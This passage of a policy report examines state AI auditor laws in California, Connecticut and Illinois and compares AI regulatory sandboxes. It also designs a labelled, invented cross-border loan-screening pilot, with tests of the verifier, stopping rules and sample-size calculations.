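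The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by an auditor. A registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. That would have been a better protection, because an auditor can be lenient in the hope of a later job offer.

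Neither California law requires a company to hire an IVO. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires major developers of the most advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A developer that expects a bad result could decline to volunteer in Connecticut but could not avoid the Illinois audit. The Illinois law would not cover a small company with a risky chatbot for teenagers, though such a company might volunteer in Connecticut.

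The UK government hopes to build a market for AI assurance. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in that market and estimates that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. These figures show that companies will pay for some kinds of assurance, but they don't measure how good the checks are. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reports that supporters want to turn it into a profession.

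### Will verifiers compete to be lenient?

A company seeking verification has a reason to pick the verifier most likely to grant it. In Hadfield and Clark's theory, the government prevents this by setting one outcome that every private regulator must achieve. Connecticut has kept the competition but weakened this safeguard by letting each of the five verifiers propose its own acceptable level of risk. In the chatbot example, the lenient applicant would be cheaper and easier to satisfy.

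Companies could also try several verifiers in turn. Suppose a chatbot should fail, but each verifier has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the company goes to all five, and the verifiers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Section 47 does not require a company to disclose earlier failures. The department could reduce this problem by asking verifiers to report every company that fails or withdraws.

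Fathom expects the opposite, a "race to the top" in which verifiers compete by developing better tests. This could happen if customers, insurers and courts can tell a strict verification from a loose one. A school choosing a chatbot would need to see what the verifier tested, what limit it set and how the chatbot performed. The department could use the vague public transparency requirement to demand that participants publish all three. If it doesn't, buyers will see only that five verifiers have the same state approval, and will probably choose on price.

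The other main reply is that the department can revoke approval. A verifier that passes dangerous products could lose its business in the state, and this threat may keep verifiers careful. The threat is credible only if the department has staff who can recognise a bad test and enough other verifiers to take over the work. Without a guaranteed budget, the department may have neither.

*Both eyes open* (2023) mathematically models a market in which private regulators compete for AI companies and a government decides how to reward the regulators. The model assumes that the government can force every company to use at least one regulator before deploying advanced AI. In Connecticut, companies can decline to take part, so the pilot will provide little evidence about a compulsory market.

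### Different standards in every state

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 in a letter to its author. It argued that methods for auditing AI are still developing, that California had not yet decided which uses of AI need an outside check, and that the state might depart from international standards. It also complained that the bill did not require an IVO to have a minimum level of experience, be accredited, or have its methods independently validated.

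The complaint about qualifications applies even more strongly to Connecticut, whose law contains no approval criteria. But the Alliance has an interest in the outcome. It recommends risk management programmes and impact assessments, which its members could carry out on themselves. Its members are also divided, since OpenAI supported both California laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

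Good evidence supports the claim that the methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) identifies advantages in outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest, but warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. This is a reason for caution about giving verification much legal force. It is a weaker reason to oppose a small pilot with an end date, since such a pilot is one of the better ways to find out which methods work.

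Differing state rules burden companies that operate in all 50 states, and Connecticut alone could end up with five different standards for one kind of chatbot. Supporters reply that states do not need identical rules. In Hadfield and Clark's model, one private regulator can hold licences in several places, so a company can gain access to all of them through one process. Connecticut's evaluation must also recommend legislation that would let Connecticut and other states recognise each other's verifiers. Recognition will be difficult while each verifier defines acceptable risk for itself, because another state would have to examine five sets of limits before deciding which to accept.

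### Is the legal benefit too cheap?

The first version of SB 813 offered developers much more protection than Connecticut does. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person would then have had to prove that the developer had been careless despite the certificate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described the bill as giving civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. That overstates the protection, since a plaintiff could rebut the presumption, but the concern was sound because a company could have paid for an easy test and passed much of the burden to the people its product injured.

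California lawmakers removed the presumption, so under the state's final law an audit's compliance with an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive. Connecticut's rule gives the company a similarly modest benefit and excludes verifications from state enforcement altogether. An injured teenager's parents lose little if the verification was weak, as long as they can find out how the verifier did the test. The words "state-approved" might still impress a jury, so judges should let both sides explain what the approval covered.

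The Business Software Alliance raises the opposite worry, that even a modest rule could make voluntary audits compulsory in practice. If juries hear that careful companies get audits, a company without one may look careless. The Alliance wanted California to specify that not having an audit cannot by itself prove fault. That would be fair to small companies that cannot afford a verifier, and Connecticut could add the same protection.

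A modest benefit may also attract few companies. Fathom acknowledges in its workshop summary that demand for independent assurance is not yet strong and that investors hesitate to fund it. If only two or three companies sign up, supporters are likely to ask for a stronger legal reward. Before granting one, the legislature should check whether the verifiers' tests predict harm in real use, because a presumption of reasonable care would make a bad test much worse for injured people.

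## How the pilots compare and how to design a sound one

Connecticut will let each verifier propose an acceptable level of risk, and companies will choose whether to take part. Other programmes made different choices about who checks an AI system, what evidence the checker uses and who learns the result.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Real people exposed | Relief from rules | Who chooses and pays the verifier | Records | Publication | What follows |
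|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AI Live Testing | Firms' customers | Waiver possible | The FCA hires an adviser; firms run the tests | No set format | FCA evaluation due early 2027 | Firm decides on release; FCA issues guidance |
| UK, AI Airlock | None | None reported | No outside verifier; companies run most tests | Varied by company | MHRA reports, with some error rates | Ordinary certification; advice on rules |
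| Singapore, paired testing | Few; most tests used copies or past data | None | Deployer chooses and may pay | No set format | Case study without results | Deployer decides |
| Utah, AI prescribing | Patients | Licensing rules | Company physicians; the state later added outside auditors | Company logs | Public agreements; yearly report to legislators | Extension, new law or end |
| EU, AI Act sandboxes | Possible, with consent | Protection from some fines | Authority supervises; no outside verifier required | Set in each plan | Yearly report; exit report if the company agrees | Conformity assessment |
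| Spain, early trial | None reported | None reported | Companies assessed themselves | Modelled on the draft Act | Guidelines | AI Act duties |
| GFIN, second round | Two live tests, no decisions about the public | Left to each country | Regulators assessed the tests | No shared decision record | Network's own review | Separate national decisions |
| AI institutes' exercises | None | None | Institutes ran the tests | Test logs, shared between teams | Joint reports | Guidance for evaluators |
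| Christchurch Call pilot | Past user data only | None | OpenMined researchers; Microsoft pledged funds | Platforms' own logs | Results within privacy limits | No reported change |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | None directly | None | Anthropic admits METR, which takes no fee | Internal company data | Conclusions, after redaction | Anthropic decides |
| Connecticut, from 2027 | Users of verified models | None, but a limited benefit in court | Company picks a state-approved body; payer unspecified | No set format | Yearly report to the state | State evaluation by end of 2028 |

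Pilots rarely combine live use with published results. The MHRA published error rates, but for products whose output reached no patient through the pilot. The FCA's trials involve real customers, and it has published no error rates so far. A company with live customers has more to lose from a bad error rate, so a regulator that wants to publish results from live use should make publication a condition of entry.

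Programmes that relax more rules do not have stricter checks. Utah lifted a licensing rule that protects patients, yet the company's own physicians reviewed the first cases. It would be safer to require any company seeking relief from a protective rule to accept a verifier with its own access to the decisions.

The organisers also seldom wrote down in advance what result would make them stop. Utah has done this best, with agreement thresholds for some pilots and a return to full review after a severe adverse event.

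None of these cases combines verifiable decision records, an independent verifier and live use in more than one country. Utah has live use and outside auditors, but only in one state and with ordinary logs. GFIN's one international live test involved reporting templates. Companies often test under confidentiality agreements, so a pilot with all three may exist without being public, but few AI sandboxes cross borders.

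### Is a live trial necessary?

Live trials are slow and expensive, and many questions can be answered without one. Jeník and Duff (2020), in *How to Build a Regulatory Sandbox*, a guide for financial regulators, advise running one only if the technology promises significant benefits and neither a rule change nor talks with the industry would settle the matter.

One of the guide's examples is an American lender that used machine learning and data on applicants' education and jobs. The regulator feared the model would discriminate by race, ethnicity, gender or age. In the test, the new model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, with average borrowing costs 16% lower, and the regulator found no discrimination in approvals. Nobody could have established this by reading the lender's documents. But the guide gives no sample size and no figures on defaults or wrongful refusals,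 so the result is only moderate evidence that customers were better off.

### An invented pilot: loan refusals in two countries

The following pilot is an invented example. The bank from the earlier examples wants to use its loan-screening system in the UK and Singapore. The bank's underwriters currently decide every application. The system would refuse the weakest applications itself and pass the rest to an underwriter.

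The regulators have to decide whether the bank may send refusals that no underwriter has reviewed. They agree on three possible answers before the trial: yes, no, or yes with conditions, such as human review for applicants with a short credit history.

They also choose a main measure, the share of applications that end in a harmful error, meaning a refusal that the bank's own lending policy would not support if the bank had the facts right. Suppose the underwriters make such errors in 2% of applications. The regulators want the new process to reduce this to 1%, because the bank is asking to remove a safeguard and should offer applicants something in return. A system could meet this target by approving almost everyone, so the regulators also require that the bank not approve more loans that customers cannot afford.

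The bank uses the same record format in both countries. Besides the usual fields of a decision record, each record shows which process handled the application and what the underwriter saw. Before the system scores an application, the applicant gets a numbered receipt with a hash of the application. Every hour, the bank sends a new Merkle root to the verifier and both regulators.

Record-keeping starts three months before the AI is switched on. The OECD advises regulators to collect baseline data before a test. The 2% figure has to be based on the same definition and come from the same reviewers as the later results. Otherwise, a stricter reviewer could make the new process look worse than it is.

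### Letting the AI advise before it decides

For the next three months the system gives advice but makes no decisions. To limit automation bias, each underwriter decides before seeing the system's recommendation. The underwriter may then change the decision but must give a reason. The records will show how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it led an underwriter to abandon a sound decision.

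A regulator in Singapore made a similar comparison for PolicyPal, a tool that looks for gaps in people's insurance cover. According to Jeník and Duff, an insurance professional who reviewed the same policies in person found similar gaps, and the regulator approved the product.

This stage protects applicants well, but it cannot show how the system performs when no underwriter is involved, which is what the bank is asking for.

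### Testing the verifier with planted errors

A verifier that reports few errors may have checked a good system or may have missed the errors. An evaluator can plant errors to find out which. In this example, a university team creates 60 fictional applications that deserve approval and has the bank log them as refused. The team mixes in fictional refusals that are correct to measure how often the verifier raises a false alarm.

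Suppose the verifier finds 45 of the 60 planted errors, a detection rate of 75%. With only 60 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%. If the verifier found 30 harmful errors among the real refusals it reviewed, the best estimate of the true number would be 30 ÷ 0.75, or 40. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, so the evaluator should model the planted errors on past complaints.

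Missing records need their own test. The evaluator has the bank delete 20 fictional records after the bank has sent out the root, and keep another 20 out of the log. The root should expose every deletion. The verifier can find the unlogged records only through applicants' receipts, including those the evaluator holds for its fictional applicants. A verifier that misses all 20 unlogged records has probably relied on the log alone.

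A few senior people at the bank and both regulators have to know about the plan, or a planted error could set off a real investigation. The evaluator gives each regulator a sealed list beforehand. Afterwards it restores the deleted records and makes sure no fictional case remains in the bank's statistics or at a credit bureau. The team could rehearse all this without real customers. For new sandboxes, Jeník and Duff recommend such a rehearsal, which they call "a sandbox for a sandbox".

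### Gradual release and stopping rules

| Stage | Who can refuse an applicant | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, three months | Underwriters | The log matches outside counts |
| Advice only, three months | Underwriters | The AI makes no more harmful errors than the underwriters, and the verifier passes its test |
| Comparison | Underwriters in one group, the AI or underwriters in the other | Harmful errors fall and unaffordable loans do not rise |
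| Limited release, six months | The AI or underwriters, for up to a fifth of applications | No stopping rule applies, and the evaluator has reported |

In the comparison stage, the bank assigns each application at random to its underwriters or to the new process. Outside underwriters review every refusal in both groups within five working days, without knowing which process produced it. If they find a harmful error, the bank offers the loan and pays compensation, so the review limits the harm from errors as well as measuring them. The outside underwriters also check a sample of approvals to see whether the customers can afford the loans.

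The OECD recommends clear triggers for pausing or ending a test, and procedures that set out who responds and how quickly. One trigger here stops the trial in a country if reviewers find 18 or more harmful errors in the first 500 applications that go through the new process there. If the new process made harmful errors at the underwriters' rate of 2%, the expected number would be 10, and chance would produce 18 or more just over 1% of the time. If it made them at twice that rate, the trigger would stop the trial about 70% of the time. Any sign that the bank has altered a record should also stop the trial at once.

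The regulators should not end the comparison early just because the results look good. If they test for success every month and stop at the first favourable result, the risk of wrongly declaring success rises well above the planned 5%.

### How many applications the comparison needs

The regulators use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means they accept a 1 in 20 chance of reporting a difference when there is none. They also want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% if it is real. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.01, the number of applications in each group is roughly

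n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 applications in each group. The reviewers would expect to find about 46 harmful errors in the underwriters' group and 23 in the other.

Each regulator needs 4,600 applications from its own country to decide on local evidence. The regulators could save money by pooling 2,300 from each country, but a large improvement in the UK could then hide a worse error rate in Singapore.

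### When a pilot is too small

Many pilots will have far fewer cases, and their chance of detecting the same improvement is low.

| Applications in each group | Expected harmful errors | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 and 2.5 | 15% |
| 500 | 10 and 5 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 20 and 10 | 45% |
| 2,300 | 46 and 23 | 80% |

If a trial with 500 applications in each group finds 10 errors under the old process and 5 under the new one, the observed error rate has halved. However, the true change could plausibly be anything from an improvement of 2.5 percentage points to a worsening of 0.5. The trial would be too small to show whether the new process reduces errors, so the bank might announce that its system halves them while a critic could say that there was no significant difference.

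The simplest remedy is to run the trial for longer. If that is impossible, the regulators can have the system and the underwriters judge the same applications, as in the advice-only stage. If the underwriters also make errors on half of the applications the system gets wrong, the regulators would need only about 1,600 applications in total, because both sides would judge the same easy and hard cases. But this compares the system's recommendations with human decisions and does not test the new process in use.

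The regulators could also measure a more common error, such as any departure from the lending policy, however minor. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5% takes only about 430 applications in each group. This helps only if minor errors and harmful ones tend to rise and fall together.

If none of these options works, the pilot can still test the records, the complaints process and the stopping rules. The regulators should then publish the range of plausible error rates and keep the underwriters' review in place. If they found no errors, the zero-error bound from Utah's pilots would give them a ceiling on the error rate, but it would not show that the new process was better than the old one.

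### Who judges the result

The evaluator should be separate from the regulators, who designed the trial, and from the verifier, which cannot fairly report on its own detection rate. According to Jeník and Duff, an independent auditor prepares the final report on a sandbox test in Bahrain, but in Kenya the company under test prepares it.

The two regulators should appoint the university team before the baseline stage, pay it a fixed fee and give it the right to publish. These terms would provide much of the independence an auditor needs in funding, access, method and publication. The team should publish its analysis plan before the first live refusal, so that nobody can switch to a more flattering measure later. It should also report how quickly the regulators reacted when a stopping rule applied.

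The OECD suggests that evaluators say whether the results validate, partially support or disprove the pilot's hypothesis. Evaluators should add a fourth option, that the trial was too small to tell.

### A governance checklist

Organisers of most live pilots need to settle the points in the table before the first case. A pilot in two countries also needs a cross-border agreement.

| Point | What the loan pilot would do |
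|---|---|
| Legal authority | Each regulator names the law that allows the trial and confirms that software may lawfully refuse a loan |
| Responsibilities | A signed agreement names a person for each task and sets deadlines |
| Consent or notice | Applicants learn about the trial before they join; those who decline get an underwriter on the same terms |
| Complaints and compensation | One contact point in each country, a human review within five working days and insurance to cover claims |
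| Data protection | Personal data stays in its own country, and the bank keeps it until the period for complaints has passed |
| Incidents | The bank reports serious ones to both regulators and the verifier within 24 hours |
| Conflicts of interest | The verifier and evaluator disclose all income from the bank and accept no jobs there for a year afterwards |
| Failures | The evaluator publishes error counts, the planted errors that the verifier missed and the reason for any halt, with or without the bank's consent |
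| Relief | Any waiver covers one named rule and lapses on a fixed date; an extension requires a published evaluation |

Some regulators have no clear legal power to run such a trial. Jeník and Duff note that Kenya's capital markets law provides for a sandbox, while countries such as Colombia and Lithuania sought new legislation. They also advise regulators to reserve the right to request more information, visit the company and end the test, and to let the company leave it in an orderly way.

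Consent affects the pilot's statistics as well as its ethics. The bank should ask all applicants for consent first and randomise only those who agree. If it assigned them to groups before asking, more people might drop out of the AI group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

Even some established sandboxes have lacked consumer safeguards. In a 2019 survey of 23 financial regulators with sandboxes, CGAP, a financial inclusion research group based at the World Bank, found that almost 70% had such safeguards in place and 52% granted temporary waivers from full licensing.

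### Staff and money

CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*, a summary of the same survey, reports budgets from $25,000 to more than $1 million and between 1 and 25 full-time staff. Part of the gap in budgets may exist because only some regulators included salaries. The sandboxes with the most money and staff also accepted the most applications.

Jeník and Duff consider three to five people enough for a sandbox team in most cases. That seems reasonable for processing applications and answering legal questions, but it is probably too few for a trial like the loan pilot, which also needs statisticians, engineers who can check a log and people to handle complaints. Jeník and Duff also warn that sandbox teams often consist of junior staff who lack technical depth, and suggest naming a contact in each specialist department or hiring outside experts.

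Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the 2019 United Nations and Cambridge report that Allen cites said they had significantly underestimated the resources their sandbox would need. Few regulators pass the cost on to participants. Only one in CGAP's survey charged an application fee, and the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, does not ask companies to cover its sandbox expenses.

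Reviewing refusals would be a large expense in the loan pilot. If a quarter of the 4,600 applications in a country end in refusal, outside underwriters have 1,150 to review. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every refusal, the work takes about 770 hours per country, or nearly one person's working year for both countries. The bank should pay for the reviews, since it wants the change, but the regulators should choose the reviewers.

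Verification can cost more in the second country than its organisers expect. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes how evaluators adapted a standard bias test that ignored caste for use in India. Before running any experiments, they checked the question templates by hand, had people verify them, translated them into seven languages, checked the translations and devised new metrics. Access to a closed model can add thousands of dollars to the cost. The bank's fairness tests would need similar local work in Singapore.

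A regulator that cannot afford this should consider an innovation hub, which offers companies advice without a live test. In CGAP's survey, hubs accepted 170 applications on average, compared with 13 for sandboxes. Hubs can answer many more legal questions for the same money, but they provide no evidence of how a system treats customers.

### Where industry and civil society disagree

Industry advice focuses on getting companies to take part. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), from a data policy think tank backed by companies, recommends confidentiality agreements, a collaborative approach and lenient enforcement for participants who act in good faith. Leniency can include a comfort letter, which tells a company it will not face immediate penalties. CIPL also wants regulators to stand by their conclusions unless the product changes materially or unforeseen harm appears.

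Civil society groups focus on the people in the trial. In July 2026, 78 organisations asked the US Senate to remove "AI Innovation Labs" from the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets. The labs would have let financial companies test AI under reduced rules. The groups accept that AI can cut costs and detect fraud, but want it to meet the same legal obligations as other financial technology (JURIST, *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act*, 2026). Consumer Federation of America (2026) added that the bill would reward small firms for staying small, because they could lose their exemptions if they grew. The Senate failed to advance the bill in September (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026), so there are no results from such labs to settle the argument.

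The same dispute surrounds the SANDBOX Act. Public Citizen objects that a company would get its waiver automatically if the agency did not respond within 90 days. CADE's *Civil society coalition urges US Congress to reject SANDBOX Act exemptions* reports fears that temporary waivers would become permanent, since the White House science office would recommend repealing or amending the waived rules through a fast-track procedure. The law firm Steptoe, which views the bill favourably, notes that companies would have to notify consumers and that waivers would not affect existing consumer claims. But a customer may still have no claim if the company has a waiver from the rule it would otherwise have broken.

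The two sides are closer on publication. CIPL supports exit reports or summaries, and cites Norway's data protection authority, which publishes a detailed report on every sandbox project. CIPL's main concern is commercial secrets. The loan pilot could keep the bank's code and scoring rules confidential while publishing its error counts, which would reveal little to a competitor.

The sources differ more over who should help design a pilot. CIPL's advice to regulators is mostly about working with companies and other regulators. A coalition letter hosted by the Writers Guild of America West complains that the SANDBOX Act would have agencies consult businesses and technical experts, but apparently not the people at risk of harm. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026) also calls for civil society and affected communities to participate actively. The European Commission's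 *Innovating Together* (2025) accepts that inclusive sandboxes may need more resources but argues that they deliver greater value. In the loan pilot, a debt advice charity could help define a harmful error before the baseline stage, when the definition would still be easy to change.

Relief is the hardest point to reconcile, but the loan pilot can largely avoid it because the regulators can learn how the system performs without suspending consumer or discrimination law. They could still offer the bank a comfort letter for errors it reports promptly and compensates in full. This would encourage honest reporting, and applicants would keep their right to sue.
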